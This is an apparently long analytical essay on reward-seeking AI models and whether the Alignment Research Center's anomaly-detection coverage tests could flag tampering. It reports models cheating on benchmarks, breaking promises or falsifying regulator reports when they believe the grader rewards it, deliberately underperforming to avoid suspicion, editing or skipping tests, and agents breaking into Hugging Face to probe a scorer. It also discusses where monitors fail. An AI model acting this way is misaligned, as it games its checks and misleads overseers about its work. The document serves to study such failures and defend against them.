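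Models differ widely in how much they cheat. On *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measures exploits by models that use tools, the exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of the tasks, so a model can be capable without exploiting its tests. Some cheating went beyond reading leaked answers, as when OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero tried to change a task's constraints so that they could succeed, especially on harder versions.

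A rate of zero is a good result for behaviour but weak evidence about motive, because a reward-seeker that expects to lose points for cheating would also score zero. A rate of 13.9% doesn't establish a desire for reward either, because a model with a few bad habits could easily reach it.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Anthropic, 2024) tested whether a model would tamper with its own reward. The model was trained on a series of tasks it could game in increasingly serious ways, then given a chance to rewrite its reward function. It did so in well under 1% of roughly 33,000 trials. A consistent reward-seeker that understood the opportunity would have taken it far more often. But the model occasionally went further than anything it had practised, which would not be expected from a fixed set of habits. The result fits a model with mostly learned habits that generalise a little, though the model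 tested was much weaker than those of 2026.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI ran an experiment close to the first row of the table. They gave a model false beliefs about what its grader rewards and measured whether its behaviour followed those beliefs.

To do this, they fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, written as if some claim were true. They didn't simply state the claim in the prompt because the model might not believe it, or might recognise a test and act on what it thought the testers wanted. When they did state such a conflict openly, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote the code that the user would prefer.

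They began with choices that have no right answer, such as whether to build a list in Python with an explicit loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. One copy of the model read that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. Another copy read the reverse. The copies then did ordinary coding tasks. In the simplest form, the measurement is

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when users prefer them)

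A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The documents need to describe a conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, the models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. One model, which the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must approve of following EU law, and used comprehensions.

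To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The measurements mostly identified the party each version was trained to please. In short Python tasks where the grader and users disagreed, the version trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favour. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues blame weak training of that version, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader.

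They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the gaps changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had merely become more responsive to documents of any kind. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed in the other two.

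### Breaking a promise for the grader

Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then found that it could complete its task only with that tool. One copy of the model was given documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished.

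| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is the best evidence here for reward-seeking. If the late checkpoint were simply set on finishing tasks, it should have broken its promise with either set of documents. But it nearly always kept the promise when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, even though that meant leaving the task unfinished. A second experiment, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern, with a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

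The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the same rate before it read any documents, so the 87% is less dramatic than it looks. Its behaviour changed only when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, so its honesty in that condition might disappear if it came to believe that nobody was checking. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises, probably because reading so much about promises made honesty more prominent.

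These results do not settle whether the counterexample to the coverage test applies. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, for whatever reason. A schemer that pleases graders to avoid modification would therefore count, and the coverage test might catch it. The checkpoints also came from a run without safety training, so the 87% is not an estimate for any released product.

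The team also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit their tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after this training. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, it rose from 2 to 15. Learning a few specific exploits would not alone make a model copy its grader's preferences in Python style, so the gpt-oss-120b result suggests that the exploits had become part of a more general tendency to follow the grader. Kimi K2.5 moved in the same direction, but this tendency does not explain most of its behaviour.

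According to Højmark and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) and others found that training a model on overt reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) increases misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. Developers can reduce this effect with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable. The same exploit has different effects when the instructions permit it, which suggests that the model learns more than an isolated habit. However, it may learn a general disregard for instructions rather than a desire for reward.

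### Signs of the grader in a model's reasoning

Models sometimes write about graders while they work. Højmark and colleagues found such reasoning in 30% to 32% of the o3 checkpoints' transcripts on tasks designed to reveal it, and actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Anthropic documented Claude Mythos obtaining the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitting a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is consistent with the penalty-avoiding reward-seeker that Christiano describes, but not with a model that maximises its immediate score regardless of the consequences. A task-obsessed model might also do this to get its result accepted.

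A model's written reasoning is incomplete evidence. The model can try to satisfy the grader without mentioning it, or write "to get a high reward" when it only means doing the job well. Researchers have therefore looked for traces in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

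According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited environments differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. When researchers changed the model's activations to suppress its representation of the grader, its behaviour shifted and its training reward fell. So some of its success in training depended on representing the grader, which Turner's tidying robot would not need to do. This is evidence that reward-seeking is part of the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the network scores every option and picks the best.

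### Two cases from 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR uses such tests to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's June 2026 post on the model, the estimated horizon was longer if runs in which the model cheated were counted as successes rather than failures, and METR did not regard its figures as robust.

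The model aimed its cheating at the hidden tests, so this was more than careless work that happened to pass. A reward-seeking model would try to find out what was in those tests, but so would a model that treated passing them as its task. The cheating could therefore reflect either reward-seeking or task obsession, and the cheating rate doesn't show which.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. In August, METR reported in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Cotra, summarising the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, wrote that the agents had developed "a universal cheat".

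An agent that only wanted to solve its assigned problem would have had more use for the answers than for the scorer, so the agents' interest in the scorer suggests reward-seeking. But these agents were in an evaluation, where doing the task well and scoring well are almost the same aim. The attack also fits Christiano's description of current systems as "obsessively focused on their short-term goal". He thinks they would attempt a takeover only if it helped with the immediate task.

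The coverage test may face the same difficulty whether the model cares about the task or about having it marked as complete. In either case, if one planning mechanism looks for whatever will get the task marked as complete, it can explain both ordinary diligent work and a break-in. Learned habits would be easier to catch, but they don't explain well why hundreds of agents coordinated an attack to find out how a scorer worked.

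## Can a stricter coverage test flag the harm?

The plain coverage test checks whether the whole explanation of good training behaviour also accounts for a new case. Christiano proposed a stricter version in an appendix to the Alignment Research Center's original post. The supervisors search for a sub-explanation (a subset of the explanation's mechanisms) that accounts for nearly all of the training behaviour but not for the new case, and they flag the case if they find one.

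His reason, which was unrelated to reward-seekers, was that a real network is probably a mess of heuristics. An explanation of why the diamond looks safe on camera might therefore list a thousand separate reasons, and tampering might be one of them. Even if nobody tampered with the cameras in any training example, tampering may have had a small probability in those examples, and a good explanation would include it. The complete explanation would then cover a real case of tampering, so the plain test would not flag that case.

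### Leaving out the rare reasons

Suppose the explanation consists of N separate reasons, and reason k accounts for a share p_k of the cases in which the diamond looks safe, with the shares adding up to 1. The supervisors don't know which reasons are bad. But if they prepared the training cases carefully, they may be confident that the bad reasons together account for no more than some small share ε. Any set S of reasons could then be the complete list of good ones if

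sum of p_k over the reasons in S ≥ 1 − ε

Christiano calls such a set "plausibly good". For a new case x, the supervisors compute

coverage(x) = minimum, over all plausibly good S, of the fraction of the effect in x that S explains

If the minimum is low, they assume the worst and flag the case.

The stricter test gives a guarantee that the plain test lacks. If the bad reasons account for no more than ε, the set of all the good reasons is one of the plausibly good sets. That set explains nothing in a case due entirely to tampering, so the minimum is zero and the supervisors flag the case without having to work out which reason was tampering. The guarantee does not hold if ε is too small or if a reason is good in some cases and bad in others.

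Real explanations will not divide into separate reasons this neatly, but Christiano was optimistic that the same test would work for them, with sub-explanations replacing sets of reasons. Xu described the idea to Filan as keeping whatever mechanisms explain 99.9% of the variance in training, which corresponds to an ε of 0.001.

### An example with five reasons

Suppose five reasons account for 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01 of the good-looking results in training (the numbers are invented), and the supervisors set ε at 0.02. A sub-explanation must then keep at least 0.98 of the total. The supervisors can drop the fifth reason, which leaves 0.99, but not the fourth, which would leave 0.96. They therefore flag a new case due to the fifth reason and pass a case due to any of the others.

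The test has worked if the fifth reason is tampering, but it has raised a false alarm if that reason is a rare honest method, such as a backup lock that engages in one case out of a hundred. The supervisors cannot use the test to distinguish these cases, because its result depends only on how common each reason was in training.

If the fourth reason is tampering, the test doesn't flag it, because the supervisors assumed that bad reasons made up at most 2% of the training cases and tampering made up 4%. Raising ε to 0.05 fixes this. The supervisors can then drop the fourth and fifth reasons together and still cover 95% of the training cases, so they flag cases due to either.

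A new case can also have more than one cause. With ε at 0.02, if 70% of the effect comes from the first reason and 30% from the fifth, the coverage is 0.7. The supervisors then have to decide whether that is low enough to flag.

A larger ε catches more tampering but produces more false alarms. If a case has a single cause, the supervisors flag it if and only if that cause's share is at most ε.

| ε | Reasons the supervisors can drop | Share of ordinary cases they flag |
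|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Fifth | 1% |
| 0.05 | Fourth, fifth | 5% |
| 0.10 | Third, fourth, fifth | 15% |

In the last row, the supervisors flag more cases than ε might suggest, because a case fails if any one sub-explanation does not cover it. One sub-explanation can leave out the third reason and another can leave out the fourth and fifth, although no single one can leave out all three, since that would keep only 0.85.

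The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives an extreme version of this, in which ε is one in a billion and a billion equally important factors, perhaps types of object permanence, drive the behaviour. If a diamond looks safe because of any one of these types, the test cannot distinguish this from tampering, so the supervisors would flag every ordinary case. ARC considers such failures manageable. The supervisors could choose a smaller ε, or ask the AI for plans that rely on the usual reasons in roughly the usual proportions. A smaller ε is safe only if tampering was even rarer in training, which depends on how trustworthy the training signal was.

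A large network would have far too many sub-explanations to try one at a time. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's post, Charlie Steiner worried that checking the first AI would take a second AI, and checking the second might take a third. Christiano replied that finding an explanation, and then a sub-explanation that fails on the new case, are problems in NP, meaning that solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. The supervisors therefore wouldn't have to trust whatever did the search, because they could check for themselves that a sub-explanation covers the training cases and misses the new one. If the search finds nothing, though, they can't tell whether the case is normal or the search wasn't good enough.

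### Replacing a decision that never varied

Kumar worried that one explanation might fit both safe and stolen diamonds. In the comments, he supported this worry by distinguishing two explanations of the predictor's output. The first is that there is a diamond in the vault, the cameras work and the predictor is accurate. The second describes only circuits in the predictor's weights. On a strange input, the circuits might run exactly as they did in training even though the first explanation is false.

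Christiano replied that the first explanation would not qualify, because a heuristic argument can't just assert that a predictor works. It has to show which activations are correlated and why that leads to accurate predictions. He was also untroubled by explanations that fit both settings, because the stricter test needs only one sub-explanation that accounts for training and fails on the new case. If the predictor was simply wrong and the diamond would not look safe, developers could correct it by training on the new data.

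Vikrant Varma then offered two possible counterexamples. The first was the model whose deceptive reasoning is already part of the training explanation, perhaps because it has read ARC's post about anomaly detection. Christiano's answer, described earlier, was to replace the model's decision with the constant "tell the truth".

The substitution loses none of the training behaviour, so the sub-explanation qualifies however small ε is. But this works only if the decision was constant or nearly constant in training. If the model had already deceived its supervisors in 3% of training cases, the constant would account for only about 97% of its behaviour, which is too little to qualify when ε is 0.02.

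In Varma's second counterexample, the model has an alien philosophy, with a notion of object permanence that people would reject and a robber could exploit. Christiano asked Varma for a concrete case, as he had asked Kumar, but said nobody could settle the question without a satisfactory definition of a heuristic argument.

### The reward-seeking coding agent

Whether the stricter test flags the coding agent that edits its tests depends on how the supervisors describe the agent. Suppose their explanation has a single mechanism, which estimates the score of each available action and picks the highest. Every sub-explanation has to keep this mechanism because it accounts for all of the training behaviour. It also accounts for editing the tests, so the stricter test doesn't flag the harm at any reasonable ε. The guarantee fails because the mechanism is neither a good reason nor a bad one, since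 it produced honest work in every training case but produces tampering when tampering scores better.

Now suppose the explanation lists the ways the agent earned its scores, such as correcting a faulty condition, adding a missing check or rewriting a function. Editing the tests is not on the list, so no sub-explanation covers it and the supervisors flag it. But they also flag every honest method that no training task called for, such as fixing a bug by replacing a faulty library, so the flag doesn't distinguish new honest methods from tampering.

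Christiano's substitution is more discriminating. In training, the answer to "can I edit the test files?" was always no. A sub-explanation can therefore replace that answer with a constant "no", keep the comparison of scores, and still explain just as much of the training behaviour.

In the earlier example, the supervisors had to explain a rise in the agent's expected score from 0.9 to 0.99. With the constant in place, the honest fix would still rank highest in the comparison, at 0.9, so the sub-explanation accounts for none of the rise and the supervisors flag the edit. On an easy bug, where the agent would leave the tests alone anyway, the constant makes no difference and the case passes. The supervisors would get an alarm only when being able to edit the tests changes what the agent does, which is much better than an alarm on every task with editable tests.

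But the same substitution also flags honest improvements. Suppose no training task included a debugger, but one becomes available after deployment and raises an honest fix's chance of passing from 0.9 to 0.97. A sub-explanation that replaces "is there a debugger?" with a constant "no" predicts 0.9, which leaves 0.07 unexplained. The supervisors therefore flag the agent for using the debugger, just as they flagged it for editing the tests. To flag tampering but not debugger use, they would need to know something about tampering other than that it is new.

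Xu acknowledged this problem when he discussed the AI that checks for day 50. He hoped to flag anything that stayed constant in training and later changed, but told Filan that this would probably flag too much. A model that saw only dates before 2024 in training would set off an alarm at its first date in 2024. Filan thought the problem was fundamental, and mentioned Microsoft's Sydney chatbot. Its users insisted that the year was 2023, and nobody had said anything like that in its training.

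The supervisors might not be able to make the substitution, because the agent may have no separate component that checks whether it can edit the tests. It might instead read a list of the files and tools available for each task. If that list varied during training, the explanation has to include the mechanism that reads it. One explanation could treat each entry as a separate fact, so that every new tool, file or library counts as a changed constant. Another could treat reading the list as a single mechanism that works the same way whatever the list contains. Both describe the same network correctly, but only the first lets the supervisors flag the edited tests.

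### Two true explanations of one result

The same problem arises in number theory, in an example the Alignment Research Center uses to ask whether different mechanisms can always be told apart. The Fermat test is a quick way to check whether a whole number n is prime. It uses a random whole number a smaller than n, and n passes if dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes, and almost every number that passes is prime. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17).

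The same explanation covers primes and composites such as 561. A number n passes for every a if it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The composite 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 also meets it, because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. Supervisors who stop at this explanation have no reason to flag 561. If they split it into "n is prime" and "n is composite but happens to meet the condition", they can drop the second reason, because it so rarely applies, and flag 561.

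They would also need a quick way to tell which reason applies to a given number, and mathematicians have found one. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1. The stronger test, Rabin-Miller, keeps halving the exponent. The remainder is again 1 for 2²⁸⁰, but it is 67 for 2¹⁴⁰. If 561 were prime, the first remainder other than 1 would have to be 560, so 561 is composite.

Christiano knew of no function that had two clearly distinct mechanisms but no known efficient method for telling them apart. Even so, he thought there was only about a 20% chance that a general principle guaranteeing such a method is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The principle would have to hold for all computations, and failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence when nobody can say precisely what makes two mechanisms distinct. Mathematicians also had the Fermat test for many years before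 they had a good way to exclude Carmichael numbers, so a training process might find a useful mechanism without finding a way to tell when it misleads.

The supervisors can easily tell the coding agent's two routes apart by checking which files it changed, but they have no reason to divide the explanation by route.

### Could any case prove the method wrong?

Kumar later made a more basic objection, though he was not very confident in it. A counterexample to ARC's approach would need a predictor that correctly predicts a safe-looking diamond, "knows" the diamond is unsafe, and makes a prediction that still fits the usual explanation. He argued that the last two conditions contradict each other, because if a predictor knew about the danger, its prediction would by definition not fit the usual explanation. ARC would then have defined what a predictor knows in terms of explanations and declared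 the problem solved, making the approach unfalsifiable.

Christiano disagreed. He restated the underlying claim as roughly that if every small heuristic argument that explains the model's training behaviour also applies to the new input, then the model doesn't know that anything strange is happening. He said people could look for cases where a model intuitively does know the difference between two mechanisms but no heuristic argument separates them. Or, to avoid the word "know", they could look for a plausible case where training produces a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with its sensors, and no heuristic argument distinguishes this from normal behaviour. If ARC managed to formalise and find explanations, researchers could also test the method directly on real networks. He thought Kumar was looking at a three-step plan whose third step is hard to judge before anyone knows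 how the first turned out.

The coding agent is a reasonable test of that claim. It has to represent the difference between fixing the code and editing the tests in order to compare their scores. If the claim is right, some small argument should therefore account for the agent's training behaviour but not for its editing the tests. Replacing the agent's permission to edit the tests with a constant "no" gives such an argument, so the agent is not a counterexample.

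Kumar's objection still has some force in practice. Christiano's reply shows how the method could fail once its terms are defined, but ARC has not yet defined them. Until it settles what counts as a sub-explanation, anyone defending the method can respond to missed tampering by asking for a finer explanation and to a false alarm by asking for a coarser one.

### What limits how finely an explanation can divide

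ARC has always placed some limits on this choice. In the original post, Christiano wrote that choosing a sub-explanation has to be more like picking terms from a sum than like training a classifier that can sort individual cases arbitrarily. If the supervisors had as much freedom as the classifier, they could always find a sub-explanation that covers the training cases but not the new one, so they would flag everything. The limit rules out the finest possible division, but the coding agent's single comparison and its list of routes could both count as terms in a sum.

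An explanation can also be too coarse. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists finding "sufficiently specific explanations" as one of the three major challenges for ARC's plan. It calls this challenge the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there is no simple, intuitive argument for why it should be tractable.

A former ARC researcher doubts that a suitable middle level exists. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he writes that he expects a false alarm whenever a robber brings a slightly different drilling machine, while others at ARC thought only something more outlandish would cause one. He wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful, because nobody had a working algorithm or any idea what one would look like.

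Christiano gave a firmer answer in 2026, in the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC had previously expected to leave some logical facts unexplained, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. This worried him because supervisors who accept the queen's value without explanation might accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way. ARC now aims to explain everything a network has learned to compute, and to take as given only facts about the network's training data.

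ARC also prefers the facts an explanation takes as given to be as simple as possible. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple regularity in text, so the explanation can take it as given. The claim that a model always behaves nicely when asked is about as complicated as the model itself, so the explanation has to derive it from simpler facts and the way the network works. ARC would build up one explanation of the whole network during training, without choosing what to explain with a particular question in mind. It would use extra computation to deal with unstructured details when a question required them. Christiano described the new answers as "less ambiguous, more falsifiable" than those of 2025.

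These requirements would help with the coding agent. The explanation would have to include how the network estimates the score of each kind of action, so supervisors could not stop at "picks the top score". The explanation could also take "the test files are read-only" as given, because it is a simple fact about the training tasks. Supervisors could then notice when it stopped being true.

But an exhaustive explanation would contain both the single rule for comparing scores and the many routes to a high score, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not said which parts of it a sub-explanation may leave out. One of ARC's researchers wrote in a 2026 overview of its work that it has no "periodic table of every type of structure" and no good way of encoding structure. ARC's best guess is that some form of compression will encode it. For a true reward-seeker, compression might favour the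 wrong description, because the single rule is much shorter than a list of every route, and the harm passes the test when the behaviour is described by that rule.

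## Why examine the outcome predictor instead of the policy?

The rule "pick the action with the highest expected score" explains why a reward-seeking coding agent edits its tests, but not why the agent expects the edited tests to pass. The Alignment Research Center's check for tampering examines that expectation.

### Two reasons for the same test result

The coding agent's tests can pass because the code is right or because the agent changed the tests. For an action a, the forecast splits accordingly:

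P(pass | a) = P(works | a) × P(pass | works, a) + P(broken | a) × P(pass | broken, a)

The first product is the part of the forecast that comes from working code. In the earlier example, an honest fix works with probability 0.9 and broken code never passes the original tests, so the forecast is 0.9 + 0. If the agent edits the tests and leaves the bug, the forecast is 0 + 0.99. Every expected pass in the clean training cases came from working code, so the explanation from those cases covers all of the forecast for the honest fix and none of it for the edited tests.

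Supervisors can't read off these terms, because a network has no variable labelled "the code works", so the explanation has to identify whatever plays that role. ARC illustrates this with a hypothetical neuron that seems to represent whether a person is in front of a camera. When the neuron is active, the model predicts a face on camera, and it tends to be active when people would expect someone to be there. If it really represents the model's prediction about whether someone is there, it will be inactive when the model predicts a face only because someone will tamper with the camera. ARC doesn't expect to find such a convenient neuron, but thinks the task is the same when the representation is more complicated.

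A version of the counterexample could also arise for the predictor. If the predictor forecasts test results by simulating the computer, it runs the same kind of simulation whether or not the agent has edited the tests, so "it simulates accurately" applies in both cases. But this doesn't explain why it forecasts success for the patches in the training set, since an accurate simulator would forecast failure for most patches. To explain those forecasts of success, the supervisors have to include what those particular patches do to the code. They can explain the policy's choice without this step, because once the agent has estimated the scores, comparing them determines which action it takes.

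The two targets also catch different kinds of harm.

| What the agent does | Why it chose the action | Why the tests should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes an ordinary bug | Usual reason | Usual reason |
| Edits the tests because that scores best | Usual reason | Unusual reason |
| Fixes a bug with a new algorithm because that scores best | Usual reason | Usual reason: the code works |
| Sees a trigger and hides a back door in working code | Unusual reason | Usual reason |

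In the last row, the code does everything the tests check, so examining the forecast reveals nothing wrong. Supervisors would still need to examine the policy to catch an agent like this. Examining the outcome predictor instead of the policy helps with tampering, but not with harm that leaves the measurement accurate.

### Planning by searching over predictions

In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's original post, Christiano described the simplest version of the planner he had in mind. It loops over every possible action, predicts the consequences of each, and selects one whose predicted consequences look good. A practical system would need a cleverer search, but both versions would apply the coverage test to the predictor's forecast before accepting a plan.

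The post proposes a toy version in which a robot moves around a grid, pushing rocks of various weights and colours. A diamond sits on a pressure plate that measures the weight of whatever is on it, and two cameras detect the colour of whatever is in front of them. After 200 time steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the grid. The predictor takes the starting position and the robot's actions, and predicts the camera and plate readings at every step.

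One plan traps the robber, while another lets the diamond be stolen but puts diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and an object of the right weight on the plate. If both plans produce the same forecast, a search based only on the forecast gives no reason to prefer the trap. The check is meant to reject the second plan because its good readings don't come from an undisturbed diamond.

Christiano attributes the difficulty to the search, which considers many plans and keeps the one that looks best. ARC argues that if keeping people safe becomes harder, for instance because hostile AI systems become more sophisticated, plans that only make people look safe will eventually outnumber plans that protect them. Any powerful search over predicted consequences would then need a way to distinguish the two kinds of plan.

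The planner favours a tampering plan only if the predictor forecasts that it will produce good readings. Whatever makes the plan attractive must therefore be somewhere in the predictor's computation, where the supervisors can look for it. If the predictor doesn't forecast that a trick will fool the cameras, the search would pick that trick only by luck. This no longer holds if something other than the predictor has shaped the choice of actions.

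### A new cure and an ordinary recovery

A commenter called Vaniver objected that people will often want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. If the AI designs a drug for a cancer that nobody can yet cure, supervisors can't ask whether the drug works for the normal reason, because they have no earlier cures to compare it with. Vaniver agreed that there might be a normal reason for a patient to be healthy, but doubted that the idea would extend to designs for a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy.

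Christiano replied that "you want the patient to appear on camera for the normal reason", but not to remain healthy for the normal reason. The drug works by a new mechanism, the patient recovers, and the camera records a healthy person in the normal way. Only the last step has to be normal, and it is the step that would change if the AI instead replaced the video feed with old footage.

This makes the test much less restrictive than it first appears. The Alignment Research Center argues in its post that an AI could often carry out plans no human understands, if the mechanism behind the final observation stays the same. Likewise, a coding agent could invent an algorithm that its supervisors can't follow, as long as the tests pass because the algorithm works.

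It is hard to decide where the familiar part of the chain begins. If every patient in the training cases looked healthy because they had never been ill, the explanation might include the absence of illness. A cured patient would then set off an alarm, just as the fake footage would. Christiano pointed to a possible remedy that compares two sensors, but he was more confident in the overall direction of the research than in this strategy. He also thought researchers were unlikely to be able to say much about such cases before solving the simpler problem, in which new cases resemble the training cases.

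His answer is weaker for the Dyson sphere, because nobody has clean footage of a working one. Supervisors would have to rely on familiar measurements of its effects, such as how much power reaches the ground. They could check that a power meter responds to real power, but that would not show whether the structure was safe.

### Explaining the reward itself

In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, ARC researcher Eric Neyman describes the method without mentioning a separate predictor. He starts with a model M that does exactly what its developers want on a dataset D, then asks why M gets high reward on a new input x*.

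Neyman's motivating example is a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A second camera at another angle would prevent this trick. But a sufficiently advanced AI could learn to look for loopholes in whatever oversight its developers set up, so Neyman also wants to use what happens inside the model.

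Neyman proposes finding the features that causally explain why M performs so well on D. One such feature might be the product of three activations. The supervisors could instead flag any input that produces unusual activations, but Neyman sees two problems with this. A simple detector would treat every direction in activation space as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. It might also miss an anomaly that is not a linear function of the activations.

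The supervisors then use those features to predict M's reward on x*. They could learn the reward itself by running M, but they still wouldn't know whether the old reasons are enough to produce it. If the features predict the high reward, the case passes. Otherwise, M must have earned the reward in some other way, and the supervisors flag the case.

Whether Neyman's formulation catches the coding agent depends, as with the stricter coverage test, on how the explanation describes what the agent did. His intuition is that a model's internal activity should differ between completing a task and deceiving its overseers. In a reward-seeker, such a difference is plausible in the part that predicts what each action would do, but not in the part that compares the results. His formulation therefore still needs an explanation that accounts for the action through its consequences.

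Examining the predictor also changes what the supervisors have to explain. In the diamond example, they explain a forecast, which the network computes entirely by itself. Earned reward also depends on things outside the network, such as whether a Python interpreter works. David Matolcsi, a former researcher whose critique of the plan is recommended by ARC, asked whether an explanation of earned reward would cover why the AI succeeds or only why it believes it will.

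Christiano answered in 2026 that the goal is to explain the actual success. The explanation would include learned facts about the environment, such as that typing an expression into a calculator gives an accurate result. ARC would learn these facts by training on predictions, and would like them to be roughly the facts the AI has learned. Such an explanation would contain its own outcome predictor, so Neyman's version still needs one.

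### Agents without a separate predictor

In most of today's language-model agents, one network reads the task and writes the next action. Unlike the planner in ARC's example, such an agent has no separate part that forecasts the result of every option. Because developers first train these networks to predict text, the agent can often write a reasonable forecast of what a command will do. But it can act without making a forecast, and any forecast it does write may not affect what it chooses.

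Christiano thought this case was "probably not very different", though he had thought about it less. His best guess was to train a question-answering head to describe the possible consequences of the agent's plan. A head is an extra output attached to a network, so it can use information the network has already computed. Supervisors would use the same anomaly detection to keep its answers honest.

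For the coding agent, they might ask whether the tests will pass, whether the program will open last year's files, and whether the patch changes any test. In training, the head's answers are consistent because they honestly describe the same program. A deceptive head's answers may also be consistent, but only because it computes which answers would avoid looking inconsistent. Christiano gives this difference in why the answers are consistent as an example of what anomaly detection should flag.

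This would not catch a head that was a human simulator from the start, since its mechanism would never change. Developers could reduce this risk by training the head to predict observations, such as test results, and using the actual results as labels instead of human judgements. The head would then be, in effect, an outcome predictor inside the agent, and supervisors would examine why it predicts a pass.

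That is possible only if the agent's network contains the relevant information. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect that capable agents' networks do. It proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof includes an algorithm that extracts this model from the agent's policy. The extracted model is more accurate for agents that perform better or can achieve more complex goals.

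The algorithm uses the actions an agent takes under different goals to infer what the agent expects to happen. Suppose an agent can bet that a door will open at least seven times in ten, or that it will open less often. An observer can learn something from its choice about the probability it assigns to the door opening, even if no part of the network outputs that probability. With enough such choices, the observer can reconstruct what the agent expects each action to cause.

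The original theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment and a deterministic policy. These assumptions are poorly suited to studying tampering, since nobody could hide a missing diamond if everything were observable. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly observed environments with randomness, and proves that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model of the environment. The model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the agent's goals, a measure of how much planning they require. An agent that can handle goals four times as deep therefore yields a model with about half the error.

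These results make Christiano's suggestion more plausible, but they don't provide the check. The extracted model gives the probability that one situation follows another. The coverage test also requires knowing how the network arrives at a forecast, because two networks could give the same probability for different reasons. The extraction relies on the agent competently pursuing the goals it receives, so an agent that chose differently because it recognised the questioning could make the extracted model wrong where accuracy matters most.

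Developers could avoid some of this difficulty by building agents with explicit predictors. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that such agents should acquire reusable knowledge about objects, physical dynamics and the consequences of actions. It says predictive models could help with planning, adapting to new environments and training policies. Supervisors can examine the world model as a predictor if the agent uses it to plan. But if developers use the model only to train a policy, the finished agent may act without using it, and supervisors would again need something like the question-answering head.

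### When the policy knows more than the predictor

Suppose developers add a separately trained predictor to the coding agent. In earlier training, the agent learned by trial and error that a certain setting makes the test software skip slow tests. The predictor's training data never included this setting. When the agent submits a plausible patch and changes the setting, the predictor predicts that the tests will pass because the patch looks correct. The tests do pass, but only because the software skipped the one that would have failed.

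Even if it works perfectly, the check does not flag this case, because the predictor predicted a good result for the usual reason. A planner that selected actions only through this predictor would have had no incentive to change the setting. The coding agent had one, because training rewarded its actions directly. The predictor therefore has to contain at least as much information as the policy about how an action could raise the score. This is a good reason to attach the question-answering head to the agent's own network, though the head might still fail to use all the information there.

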